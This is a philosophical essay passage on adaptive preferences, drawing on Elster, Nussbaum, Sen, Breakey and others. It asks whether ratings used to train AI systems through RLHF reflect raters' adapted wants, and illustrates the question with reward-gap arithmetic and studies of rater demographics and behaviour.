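On Nussbaum's reading, Elster's account covers only people who once wanted something and then talked themselves out of it. She argues that most of the cases that matter for women involve lifelong socialisation and a lack of information, so the women never had the want in the first place. She also points to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted women's willing devotion as well as their obedience, and used the whole force of education to get it. Elster would classify at least some of this as manipulation rather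 than adaptation, but the two are hard to separate when a girl's upbringing teaches her that submission is natural.

Nussbaum thinks Elster's account is also too broad, because it covers changes of mind that do people good. Children may want to fly like birds, and most of them are better off when they drop the idea. Nussbaum herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. People who give up such hopes adjust their wants to what they can get, usually without deliberately planning to, which is what Elster finds suspect. In Nussbaum's view, Jayamma's case is different because she had stopped expecting fair pay, which she was entitled to, while nobody is entitled to be a great singer.

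To draw this distinction, Nussbaum needs a standard that doesn't depend on what people want. She uses a list of ten central capabilities, which includes bodily health, protection from violence, education, and political and economic rights. These capabilities are opportunities, so a person who has them may decide not to use them. According to the publisher's abstract of the article version, *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. A preference is a bad basis if habit, fear, low expectations or unjust conditions have led a person to undervalue something on the list.

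The list needs its own justification, and Nussbaum does not want to ignore people's desires when she justifies it. She rejects the view that all existing preferences count equally, because it would leave Jayamma's pay unchanged on the grounds that Jayamma has accepted it. She also rejects the view that desires are irrelevant to what is good, which she calls platonism. She argues for the list mainly from a conception of what a human life requires. But she also thinks it matters that people who have had these opportunities tend to want to keep them. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, said they would not go back to their old way of living.

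By Elster's criterion, that answer suggests learning, not adaptation. The women may have wanted to be healthy all along without knowing that dirty water and flies were making them ill. If so, the programme gave them a missing fact and didn't need to correct a defective want. We can't tell from the evidence, because Nussbaum met the women after the programme had taught them what to look for. She calls their case adaptation either way, because she counts a lack of information among the causes of adaptation.

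### The three accounts applied to one case

A woman may never have wanted schooling because no woman around her had any, and she may sincerely say that she is content.

Elster's account is hard to apply to a woman who never wanted schooling, because she had no frustrated want to escape by adapting. Under his looser rule, her wants would be somewhat suspect if they were all within her reach. To apply the reversal test, one would have to open a school. If she then went from strictly preferring home to strictly preferring school, she would fail the test, but perhaps only because she had learned what schooling was like. As with Elster's farm labourer, only closing the school again would settle whether that was the reason.

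Nussbaum can reach a verdict without that experiment. Basic education is on her list, and the woman is indifferent to it because she grew up where women had none. Her indifference is therefore a bad reason not to provide a school, although she may still choose not to attend once there is one. The weakness of this approach is that its conclusion depends mostly on the list. If everyone is entitled to basic education, a government should provide the school whatever the woman wants and however she came to want it. Calling her preference adaptive mainly explains why she has not asked for one.

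If a woman who cannot read says she is content, Sen can conclude that contentment is a poor measure of how well off she is, without deciding whether anything is wrong with her preference. Nussbaum notes that although Sen has never endorsed a list of central capabilities, his examples all concern goods that would be on Nussbaum's. He is not troubled by a short man who gives up on basketball. If he didn't select among goods in some such way, he would have to count every lost ambition as a hidden deprivation.

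A preference may also matter for reasons unrelated to measuring welfare. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which concerns how far she achieves her goals, including goals other than her own good. If the village votes on whether to build a school, the woman's vote gives her a say in the decision. Her contentment is a bad measure of her welfare, but that alone doesn't show that her vote should count for less.

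The distinction also affects the argument about AI training, because a developer might treat a rating either as a measure of what benefits users or as a user's say in how the system behaves. Sen's criticism applies directly only if the developer treats it as a measure of benefit. To act on that criticism, the developer would need evidence of benefit besides the ratings, such as whether users of a tutoring system learned anything.

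Developers could apply Nussbaum's standard more easily than Elster's, because it doesn't require a history of each rater's wants. They would need to know what a comparison is about and something about the rater's circumstances. Under this standard, they would have reason to look more closely if a rater prefers an answer that tells an underpaid worker to accept her wages, but not if the rater prefers a casual tone to a formal one, however that preference formed.

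### How far people adapt to poverty

Nussbaum's cases make it plausible that people can fail to want basic goods, but a few cases that she selected cannot show how common this is. Even Vasanti, whom she counts as partly adapted, wanted the violence to end and more control over her income. Nussbaum also cites the economist Bina Agarwal, who discusses evidence that women in South Asia resist their situation in everyday ways. Someone who relied on what these women said in front of their husbands or employers could think they were content when they were only being cautious.

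Surveys of what people value also give reason to doubt that deprivation usually stops people from wanting basic goods. Fieldwork on what people think a good life requires suggests that most would endorse most of the capabilities Sen and Nussbaum defend, and that such lists leave out things people may have reason to value. This is weaker evidence about aspirations, since a woman may agree that education is valuable and still never consider it for herself. But it counts against the idea that poor people generally no longer see the worth of what they lack.

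People may also keep a want after they have stopped acting on it. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes losing a desire from being resigned. A resigned person has learned from experience that nothing she does improves her situation, or others have taught her that her wishes don't matter. She still has the desire and is unhappy, but she no longer treats it as a reason for anyone to act. Breakey argues that many criticisms of adaptive preferences are really about resignation or some other process, and that losing an unattainable desire can be good for a person.

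Breakey adds that people seem unable to adapt to widespread powerlessness as they do to other grim circumstances, and become resigned instead. He takes this as a hint that everyone needs some control over their life, which would give capability theorists a way to tell needs from mere wants. It is only a hint, because failing to adapt to a lack of control shows that the lack hurts, but doesn't show that everyone has a right to control. But if he is right about the psychology, satisfaction surveys should detect powerlessness better than Sen's argument suggests, because resigned people remain unhappy.

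The difference between resignation and a lost desire also matters for ratings. Suppose a rater has given up on getting careful medical advice but would still like it. When she sees a careful answer beside a careless one, she can pick the careful one without giving anything up, and her rating will reflect what she wants. If she has lost the desire, or has never known what careful advice looks like, she may pick the careless answer. A developer could not tell these cases apart from what she has settled for in daily life.

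## Whether an adaptive preference should count for less

Sen can refuse to measure a woman's welfare by her contentment without finding fault with what she wants. Step 2 of the argument from adaptation is the stronger claim that adaptation makes the preference itself a weaker reason. Whether that is true depends on why a preference is a reason at all, which step 1 leaves open.

Step 1 describes the arithmetic accurately. If a hundred raters split evenly between two outputs, one rater who switches from B to A moves the fitted reward gap from 0 to 0.04. If ninety already pick A, one more switch moves it from 2.20 to 2.31. A rater's pick has this effect whatever led her to make it, but the formula doesn't explain why it should.

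This section uses three people as test cases. A monk has spent thirty years in a monastery and no longer wants marriage or property. A woman who lost the use of her legs in an accident values her life and would not exchange it for another. The worker from the discussion of Elster stopped wanting a promotion after her employer froze promotions. All three are content without something many others want, but few of us would be equally uneasy about all three.

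### Three grounds for counting a preference

Economists commonly measure people's welfare by how far they get what they prefer. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above*, a paper on whether economists can correct people's mistaken preferences, economists have defended this measure on utilitarian and libertarian grounds, and as a neutral standard. The paper also draws on Hausman and McPherson's view that preferences are evidence of welfare. These defences suggest that we might count a preference because satisfying it benefits the person, because it expresses her will about her own life, or because it is evidence of what is good.

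The first consideration is benefit to the worker, illustrated here with invented scores out of ten. Before the freeze, a promotion would have brought her 9 and her present job 4. Now that she has adapted, her present job brings her 7 and a promotion would bring her 6. As long as her wants stay the same, the job she prefers is also better for her, regardless of how she came to prefer it. But if her employer lifts the freeze and her old want returns, as Elster would expect, a promotion could bring her 9 again. Her preference therefore reliably shows which job would satisfy her now, but it is a poor guide to whether the freeze should continue.

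She may also be wrong about what would satisfy her now. Breakey suspects that the people in Elster's examples often keep the desire they seem to have lost. They work up a dislike of the thing they can't have and habitually dwell on its defects. This would explain why the desire reappears so quickly once the thing is within reach. If the worker is like this, a promotion would still delight her, and satisfying her stated preference would do her less good than she thinks.

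A person's wishes deserve respect even when following them does her no particular good. Elster's complaint about autonomy concerns this kind of respect, since the worker did not direct the process that changed her mind. Breakey replies with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to profit from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, and the exploitative origin of her preference doesn't reduce that harm. Respecting Amy seems to require respecting what she cares about now.

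Evidence is different, because a preference is evidence of an option's merits only if it depends on those merits. Suppose we ask people who live one kind of life, A, whether they prefer it to another, B. Half of them judge freely and identify the better life 80% of the time. The other half have adapted and would prefer A in any case. If A is better, 90% will prefer it, and if A is worse, 60% still will. A person is therefore only 1.5 times as likely to prefer A if it is better as if it is worse, compared with four times if nobody had adapted. Someone who began with no opinion and learned that one of these people prefers A should be 60% confident that A is better, instead of the 80% that would be justified without adaptation.

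If A were worse in this example, 60% of the group would still pick it, and a reward model trained on their picks would favour A by log(60/40), or about 0.41. An analyst who knew how many people had adapted could infer from the 60% share that B was better, but nobody can work out that number of people from the picks alone. A preference for B is still as strong evidence as it would be if nobody had adapted, because people who prefer B make up 40% of the group if A is worse and 10% if it is better, a ratio of four in either case. So a complaint from someone with few options can be stronger evidence of which option is better than her neighbour's contentment.

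### Adapting as a reasonable response

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth acting on. He proposes that an adaptive preference is rational if its holder would endorse it on reflection. As Breakey explains the proposal, the holder need not have acquired the preference autonomously, so long as she could autonomously keep it.

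Breakey thinks people would usually endorse giving up a desire they have little chance of satisfying. He calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who held that happiness depends on having desires one can fulfil. A hopeless desire brings disappointment and anxiety, can be unpleasant in itself, and competes with desires that are more likely to be satisfied. It also gives power to whoever can grant or refuse what the person wants. Elster accepts a Stoic's deliberate training of his own desires, but Breakey sees no sharp line between that and what ordinary people do when they burn old photographs or tell themselves to grow up. He counts even largely unconscious changes as Hellenistic adaptation, as long as the person is at some level aware that her pursuit is failing.

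The monk passes Bruckner's test easily. Unlike the fox, who disparages the grapes, he can agree that marriage is a fine thing and still have no wish to marry. In an epigraph to the book version of Elster's *Sour grapes*, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm remarks that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it did not rest on an illusion about the grapes, since a Buddhist should see through the desire instead.

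The test depends on how the worker would react to learning that the freeze had changed her mind. She might say she is glad to have her evenings back, whatever the reason, or she might feel that she had been fooling herself.

Adaptation can also shape the values by which a person judges her wants. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. If she reflected, she would endorse her obedience, although her reluctance looks more like her own view. Bruckner admits that the idea of reflective endorsement needs more work. People can endorse irrational preferences after reflecting, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

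Breakey allows that people would not endorse an adaptation based on a mistake. His example, from Epictetus, is of young women whom men flatter from the age of fourteen and who come to stake their hopes on pleasing men. On Breakey's reading, they don't know what other chances of happiness they have or how short-lived this one is. But they would reject the preference only if reflection taught them this, and a person reflecting alone may never learn what she is missing. The test is therefore least reliable for the people Sen and Nussbaum worried about most.

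Even so, Bruckner's objection defeats the general claim that adaptation makes a preference defective. Someone who wants to keep step 2 has to say which adaptive preferences it covers.

### The fault in sour grapes

One way to narrow step 2 is to apply it only to people who resemble the fox. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. According to Colburn, Bovens thinks the fox's kind of adaptation changes how a person ranks particular things without any reasoning about things of that type. A character planner can also revise the reasons behind the ranking.

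Suppose the worker says that the supervisor's job in her department isn't worth having. If she still admires people who become supervisors elsewhere and still wants more responsibility and better pay, her low opinion of this one job conflicts with her other preferences. Her preferences are consistent if she has come to think that no job is worth giving up her evenings for. Testing for consistency is attractive in practice because it requires asking more about her present views but not knowing her history.

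Colburn rejects Bovens's proposal for reasons he takes from David Zimmerman, who objects that it relies on the content of preferences and so misses important kinds of adaptation. Thorough adaptation seems to be one of them, because a person who has lowered all her hopes together over many years may have fully coherent preferences. The test would therefore detect adaptation in a worker who gave up last month but not in one who gave up in childhood.

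Colburn's own account starts from a gap in Elster's. Elster understands autonomy only as the absence of certain faulty processes, so he can't explain what is wrong with those processes by saying that they undermine autonomy. None of his three contrasts between adaptation and character planning works as it stands, either. The first is that adaptation has causes, but character planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the process that makes us want food or sleep, and nobody thinks that hunger threatens autonomy. The third is between wants shaped by drives and wants shaped by desires about one's own desires, and Friedman's example counts against it.

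Colburn concludes that the fault is covert influence, meaning that a person's preference has an explanation she is necessarily unaware of. The influence works only while it stays hidden from her. Hunger is different, since people still want food when they know exactly why they want it. But the worker's opinion that supervising is dull may well depend on her not knowing its cause. If she realised that she thinks so only because the job is closed to her, she could hardly keep treating her opinion as something she had learned about the job.

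The influences on the monk are open. He may have chosen to follow an abbot whose methods he doesn't understand, but Colburn accepts that a person can plan her character by covert means if her decision to do so is not itself covert. A harder case for Colburn comes from Zimmerman's *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), which emphasises the role of a person's own values in building her character. Someone whose options have shrunk drastically may deliberately get rid of every desire that makes her unhappy. She hides nothing from herself, yet her case is more troubling than the monk's. Colburn can reply that her situation may be wrong even if her preference is autonomous. This seems right, since the wrong is mostly what other people have done to her options.

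Colburn gives the best explanation of why the origin of a preference could weaken it as an expression of someone's will. But a preference is weak evidence of an option's value if the person would have formed it however good the option was, whether or not the influence was covert. Suppose the worker frankly tells herself that there will be no promotions and she had better stop wanting one, and she succeeds. She has hidden nothing from herself and has done what the Stoics recommended. She would have done the same, though, however good the promotion was, so her indifference is no evidence of whether promotions are worth having.

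### Disabled people's testimony

The disabled woman's case raises a different objection to step 2, which is that calling her preference adaptive may insult her. Barnes makes this objection to Nussbaum's approach in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), and Jessica Begon restates it in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). If Nussbaum's list includes bodily health and bodily integrity, a physically disabled person seems to lack something on it. On Nussbaum's account, if someone loses the option of having an item on the list and then prefers a life without it, that is a sign of adaptation. The woman's statement that her life is good would then count only as a way of coping, and nobody would have to consider whether it was true.

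Begon notes that this threatens to make the approach circular. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list after reflection. But if a preference is reliable only when it favours what is on the list, everyone whose preferences count will already agree with the list. Begon adds that when people flourish without some capability on the list, the theorist must either drop it or find a reason to dismiss what those people say.

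In her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes defends the mere-difference view, which holds that being disabled makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off. One can doubt that view and still accept that an inquiry shouldn't begin by denying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* makes the similar point that defining disability as harmful prejudges how it affects well-being. We also prejudge that question if we assume a high rate of adaptation among disabled people because we already believe their lives are bad.

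A non-disabled person's attachment to her own body formed in much the same way, since she prefers what she has and did not choose it from a range of bodies. The woman in our example has at least lived both with and without a disability, which Elster accepted as a reason for a utilitarian to give a person's view extra weight. This doesn't prove that she has learned rather than adapted, since nobody can reverse the accident to find out whether her preference would reverse too. But most of the people who pity her have experienced only one of the two conditions.

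Begon accepts much of Barnes's criticism of Nussbaum and replies by separating two meanings of "adaptive preference". A preference may be a poor guide to a person's own interests or to what people are entitled to. Only the first implies that the person is irrational. Begon applies this to the Bengal widows. A widow might eat less so that her children can eat more, because she cares about them more than herself or expects them to support her later. She understands her own interests perfectly well, but it would still be unjust for a government to give widowers priority for health care because widows complain less. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, adds that all adaptive preferences are nonautonomous, even when they are rational. Her argument doesn't seem to need this claim, which is hard to reconcile with a widow who understood what she was choosing.

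Begon also observes that the same preference can support different conclusions, depending on the judgement behind it. If a celibate monk sees the value of the sexual relationships he forgoes, his celibacy is no evidence that the opportunity for them is worthless. But an asexual person who finds that opportunity unimportant, and whose life is going well, provides some evidence that people can flourish without it.

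We can divide the disabled woman's testimony in a similar way. That she values her life is good evidence that lives like hers can go well, and a theory that rules out this evidence in advance cannot claim to respect her. But suppose she no longer wants to visit the town library, which has steps and no ramp. Her lack of interest is a poor reason not to build a ramp. We can say this without questioning what she thinks of her life as a whole, and she would probably agree. Barnes's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats a whole group's preferences as defective, but it leaves room to doubt particular preferences when we can identify a specific limit behind them.

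### Origin and benefit

The philosopher Dale Dorsey takes no position on whether the standard examples of adaptive preferences are objectionable, but he argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Two cases show why someone might agree. Two women go without medical care and say they prefer it that way. One gave up hoping for a doctor years ago, while the other has had a doctor next door all her life and avoids him on a whim. If going without care is bad for the first woman, it is presumably just as bad for the second, so adaptation can't be what makes it bad.

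Suppose the worker has a colleague who never wanted a promotion, even when she could have had one. Both women now enjoy their evenings and benefit from them equally. If a developer counts preferences only because satisfying them benefits people, it should give the two women's preferences for their evenings equal weight. Anyone who would give the worker's preference less weight has to hold, as Elster does, that autonomy matters apart from benefit.

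Dorsey's argument has less force when we use preferences as evidence. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right in a room at 20 degrees, but its reading is worthless as evidence because it would be the same in a colder room. The adapted worker may likewise be right that her present job suits her best, but her saying so adds little to our reasons for believing it if she would have said it even if it were false. So the origin of a preference affects what we can conclude from it, even where it doesn't affect the benefit of satisfying it.

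A drawback of this defence of step 2 is that adaptation is no longer a special case, since a whim or an advertising campaign can also produce a preference that doesn't depend on the merits of the option. Unlike whims, though, adaptation tends to shift many people's preferences in the same direction.

### Authority for the holder and weight in a collective decision

Breakey defends Hellenistic adaptation and concludes that the preferences it produces deserve respect. They give the person who holds them genuine reasons to act, utilitarians should count them, and anyone seeking her consent must take them seriously. But he argues that they give no good reason to distribute opportunities to other people one way rather than another.

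His argument depends on why the preference was reasonable. A woman in a society that shuts women out of most work may sensibly decide that she doesn't want a career, because in her circumstances she is happier without the desire. That reason would not apply to her daughters if they grew up in different circumstances. If she concludes that working life is wrong for all women, she has moved from "it was unwise for me to want this" to "this is not worth wanting", which on Breakey's reading is the fox's mistake. A government that cited her preference as a reason not to open careers to other women would make the same mistake.

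This seems to conflict with counting adaptive preferences in a utilitarian's calculations, because utilitarians use those calculations to distribute things. The two positions are consistent if the woman's preference counts only towards how much a policy benefits her. Her contentment at home belongs in the total as one person's contentment, but the utilitarian can't infer from it how content her daughters would be.

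This view gives sensible results in the test cases. Nobody may force the monk to leave his monastery, the disabled woman to have an operation, or the worker to accept a promotion. But the monk's indifference to property is no reason to take away other people's, and the worker's indifference to promotion is no reason to keep the freeze for staff who join next year.

Pooling does not distinguish between these uses of a preference. Suppose that a hundred workers compare two answers to a question about how to do well at work. One answer advises the user to make the best of her present job, and the other helps her ask for a promotion. Eighty have employers who have frozen promotions, and they pick the first answer because they have given up on being promoted. The other twenty could be promoted and pick the second. Each group may have chosen well for itself. The pooled reward gap is log(80/20),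 or about 1.39. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength λ is 0.5, the trained system gives the first answer about 94% of the time, even to users whose employers would promote them.

This can happen even if none of the eighty is irrational or deceived, so Bruckner's and Barnes's objections don't apply to the example. The problem is that preferences that fit one set of circumstances are being used to choose answers for people in another. This problem would disappear if the eighty had rated answers only for workers in their own position, whose employers would never lift the freeze.

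A fair objection is that many ordinary preferences don't transfer from raters to users either. A rater who loves puns is a bad guide for users who hate them, though her preference isn't adaptive. Developers can handle differences in taste by recruiting raters who share the users' tastes. Matching raters to users isn't enough for adaptive preferences when the decision affects the limits people have adapted to. If the raters' and users' employers had all frozen promotions, the raters would be representative, but a system trained on their picks would discourage people from asking for the freeze to end, and so help keep it in place.

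A more political objection, in line with Sen's distinction between well-being and agency, is that democracies don't weight votes by why voters want what they want. But a rating is rarely a vote, since the rater has only said which output she likes better. If a developer does mean to give raters a say, it has reason to count them all equally, including those who have adapted. Breakey's argument also doesn't establish who may judge that a particular preference is adaptive.

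Step 2 therefore has to be narrower. Adaptation makes a preference weaker evidence about what is good for people who don't live under the same limits, and about whether those limits should remain. The more likely the person was to form the preference whatever the merits of the options, the weaker the evidence. Others should still defer to it in decisions about her own life, and satisfying it still counts as a benefit to her unless she still has the old desire underneath. This narrower step gives developers a reason to discount some ratings when they generalise from one group of people to another, but no reason to treat the raters' wants as defective.

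## Raters in constrained circumstances

Step 3 of the argument from adaptation is the factual claim that adaptation has produced some of the ratings on which developers train AI systems. Some raters have certainly had few options in life, but this doesn't establish step 3, because a rater's lack of options may not affect her ratings. To assess the step, we need to know what she was reporting when she made her pick, and whether her circumstances had changed it.

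### Gabriel's objection to revealed preferences

The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied Sen's argument to AI in 2020. He compared several things developers might align an AI system with, including a person's instructions, intentions, interests, and revealed preferences, meaning those an observer can infer from her behaviour. A system aligned with revealed preferences would watch what she does and help her get what she seems to want.

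Gabriel objects that people often prefer things that harm them, and that they have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. He adds Sen's point that people who have had little opportunity may have come to want less. A system that served their preferences would act on data that discrimination helped shape, and nothing would guarantee that the result was ethical or even prudent.

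Gabriel was mainly discussing a single AI system that infers one person's preferences from her everyday behaviour. What a person does depends on what she can get as well as what she wants. A woman who takes a badly paid job may still want a better one, so an observer who inferred her preferences from the job would be wrong even if she had not adapted. Asking her to compare two AI outputs removes that source of error, because she can pick either. Ratings are therefore less open to Gabriel's objection than everyday behaviour is in this respect. They are more open to it in another, because a pooled rating changes the answers other people get, while a system that misreads one woman's behaviour serves only her badly.

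In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) repeats Sen's point to explain why satisfying people's preferences may not make them better off. Li also notes that developers may know nothing about the people behind a dataset, whose choices may reflect their surroundings rather than their values. Both Gabriel and Li rely on Sen, who was writing about poverty rather than ratings, for the claim that people adapt.

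### Wants, judgments and compliance

Suppose a rater sees two answers to a question about back pain and picks the shorter one. She may have picked it because she would rather receive it, or because she judged it more accurate, regardless of her own preference. She may also have picked it because her instructions favour concise answers or she thinks her employer does. The dataset records the same choice in each case.

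Only a want can be an adaptive preference in the strict sense. A judgment that one answer is more accurate is right or wrong, and a rater who gets it wrong lacks knowledge or care. A rater who follows instructions may want something different from what she picks. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize developers for failing to distinguish wants, judgments and compliance. When a rater says which of two answers is less harmful, she is applying one norm, but the usual methods treat her pick as her overall preference.

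In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why a developer should give weight to a rater's choice. On the extension model, raters apply the developers' own preferences to cases the developers have no time to judge. On the evidence model, raters give developers new information, either about facts or about what the community thinks. On the authority model, raters are a representative sample of the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

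Adaptation matters differently under each of these models, which roughly match compliance, judgment and want. A developer who uses raters as an extension of herself can treat an adaptive preference as an error and overrule it. If she uses their ratings as evidence of what is good for people, adaptation biases them. If she has given raters authority, they are entitled to exercise it regardless of how their wants formed.

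Coyne's survey of published methods suggests that developers have differed a good deal. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Such a screen would exclude many raters with adapted preferences, but also other people who disagree with the researchers, including those who want more than the researchers thought of offering. In a project the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. Workers who decide for themselves what is helpful will probably draw on what they would find helpful, so Elster's question applies more to Anthropic's data than to OpenAI's.

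Instructions often don't make clear whose standard raters should apply. OpenAI, for example, asked InstructGPT's raters for helpful outputs without specifying whose idea of helpfulness to use. Coyne expects that, given such instructions, some raters will guess at the company's wishes, others will apply an independent standard, and others will exercise their own authority. This may be one reason raters so often disagree.

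A hired rater may also be judging an answer to somebody else's question. She then has no stake in the answer unless she imagines asking the question herself. In Kay and colleagues' experiments, people adapted only when they had a stake in the outcome, so we should expect less adaptation in these ratings than in a user's ratings of answers to her own questions.

### Three invented raters

A rater might speak a language that institutions have always served badly. The official forms, manuals and websites she knows read like word-for-word translations. When she compares two answers in her language, a full and natural one (A) and a short and stilted one (B), she picks B.

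A rater may have stopped caring how her language reads on a screen, perhaps because she switches to English for anything important. If she once hoped for better and gave up, she resembles Elster's fox. She is closer to the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh, who didn't know what they were missing, if she has never seen good technical prose in her language. Her expectations could also come from earlier AI systems, which raise further problems.

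Her low expectations may instead have lowered her standard of quality. How much this matters depends on the kind of rating. Suppose she would once have given A six points out of ten and B three, but years of bad prose have made her lenient and she now gives them eight and five. She would still pick A in a comparison, so leniency that applies equally to every answer doesn't change the reward gap. But if she gives a thumbs-up to anything she scores at five or more, B now gets one when it wouldn't have before. Leniency can also affect a comparison if she asks only whether each answer is good enough. Once both pass, she has to choose on some other basis, and may pick B because it is shorter.

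A woman might compare two replies to a user who is wondering whether to apply for a senior post. One reply encourages the user to apply, the other suggests getting more experience first, and she picks the cautious one. If she gave up such ambitions long ago and no longer likes to see them encouraged, her choice reflects an adaptive preference. But she may have watched colleagues apply and suffer for it, and judge that caution gives the user better prospects. That judgment may be correct about her own workplace. One could ask her which reply she would pick if she knew that the user's employer welcomed applications. If she switched to the encouraging reply, her first choice was probably based on a judgment about risk.

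Even that question would not always separate the two. Elster observed that the more people want something, the more likely they come to think it is. By the same process, a woman who has stopped wanting promotion may come to underestimate her chances of it, and then sincerely give her low estimate as a reason for caution.

The last rater is badly paid and works under guidelines that favour answers advising the user to consult a professional. She finds these answers evasive and would hate to receive one, but she picks them because she needs the work. Her circumstances fully explain her picks, but the picks don't reflect adaptive preferences, because she still wants a straight answer. She is like a Bengal widow who felt ill but did not tell the interviewer. If she came to like evasive answers after a year of this work, her preferences would have adapted, much as Veyne's subjects came to admire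 rulers to whom they had already submitted. She may also have adapted to the job itself and stopped hoping for better pay. That matters a great deal for her, but comparisons of AI answers don't record preferences about work.

### Who the raters are

Companies disclose little that would show how common such raters are. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align language models, reports that the workers in Anthropic's 2022 project all lived in the United States. Of these workers, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says it uses several data-work platforms, which engage and manage the people who select preferred outputs.

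*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a very different picture of OpenAI's raters. It reports that half were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that the most common age group was 25 to 34. These figures are second-hand and probably describe the raters for InstructGPT, so they may be a poor guide to who rates OpenAI's models now. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a more recent, open set of human preference data in several languages and names the two vendors that supplied the raters. Scale AI considers regional living costs when it sets pay, and Translated ensures that active raters earn at least their local minimum wage.

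Nationality and pay are poor proxies for adaptive preferences. Brandt found little sign in surveys that disadvantaged people support the existing order more than others do, and fieldwork suggests that most poor people still value what they lack. Rawat points out that the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors need not reflect society's preferences, but that is a separate problem, which would exist even if no contractor had adjusted her wants to her options.

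Researchers have better evidence that hardship makes raters compliant. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation, a broader field than preference ratings for chatbots. It reports that in poorer countries the threat of non-payment leads workers to suppress their own cultural views and guess what the client wants. Workers also have a financial reason to give quick, generic answers. Some women in South Asia do this work in secret, on cheap hardware, because of what their families expect of women.

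The evidence in the review is about workers who hide their views or hurry, though a woman who labels data in secret may well have adaptive preferences. If the threat of non-payment disappeared, a worker who had only been guessing at the client's wishes could immediately start reporting her own, while a worker whose preferences had adapted would have nothing different to report, at least until her wants changed.

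### What raters say they want

PRISM is a dataset that combines people's conversations with AI models and a survey of the same people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, reanalysed the survey, in which 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. The most common request was for truthfulness (49%), followed by friendliness and support (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%). People disagreed most visibly about whether an AI model should seem human. Among the 15% who mentioned this, 57% were in favour and 33% against.

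The researchers also checked a sample of 50 conversations. Twelve contained answers with factual claims, and they found at least one error in nine of these. Many people in PRISM were therefore asking for accuracy from systems that often failed to provide it. A few asked for empathy while doubting that an AI model could have any. This is some evidence against the idea that people generally stop wanting what they don't expect to get.

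What people left out is harder to interpret. Their answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may not mention features they take for granted. People would also not mention things that had never occurred to them or that they had stopped hoping for. For example, nobody asked for anything the researchers classed as self-respect or a sense of belonging. It seems likelier that people had never thought of software as a source of these than that they had given up on getting them from it.

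After controlling for other characteristics, the researchers found Latin American respondents about 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness. This difference might reflect adaptation to low expectations, but showing that would require more evidence, because the comparison was exploratory and the researchers say they are unsure how to interpret it. The survey also covered little of the Global South and included only people who could answer in English, so it provides the least evidence about speakers of poorly served languages.

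In two of the 50 conversations, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. These users may well have wanted the truth but failed to notice the errors. A reward model trained on such picks would learn to favour inaccurate answers even though no one's preferences had adapted. One has to rule out ignorance before attributing a bad rating to adaptation.

Raters may also change their minds when they think longer. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes a study that asked raters to consider how their identities and memories affected their judgments. Some raters' first judgments of fairness differed from their later reflections. We can't conclude that the first judgments were adaptive, because asking someone to think about her identity may give her a new opinion instead of uncovering an old one.

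### The nearest experiment

No study found so far measures whether constrained circumstances have changed what raters want from AI outputs. The closest experiment changed what raters expected of a machine. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely. Another group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster clip and a more cautious one.

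People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the competent car did, but the effect was small. If we drew one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who had seen the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and used only answers they had given with extreme confidence.

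These raters had lowered their expectations, but they probably still wanted a car that arrives quickly without hitting anything. The crash video gave them reason to think that this car could not drive fast safely. In Elster's terms, that is a change of belief, so the experiment shows that expectations affect ratings, but not that anyone's preferences adapted.

Dandekar and colleagues also argue that raters should allow for a system's limits. In their simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and some versions of it made random moves. The agent scored higher when the simulated rater assumed the correct rate of random moves. When that rate was 0.5, the agent scored an average of −7.4 with a rater who assumed this rate and −8.5 with one who assumed no random moves. When the agent made no random moves, it scored 7.9 with a rater who knew this and 3.5 with one who assumed a rate of 0.5,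 so expecting too little of the agent lowered its score.

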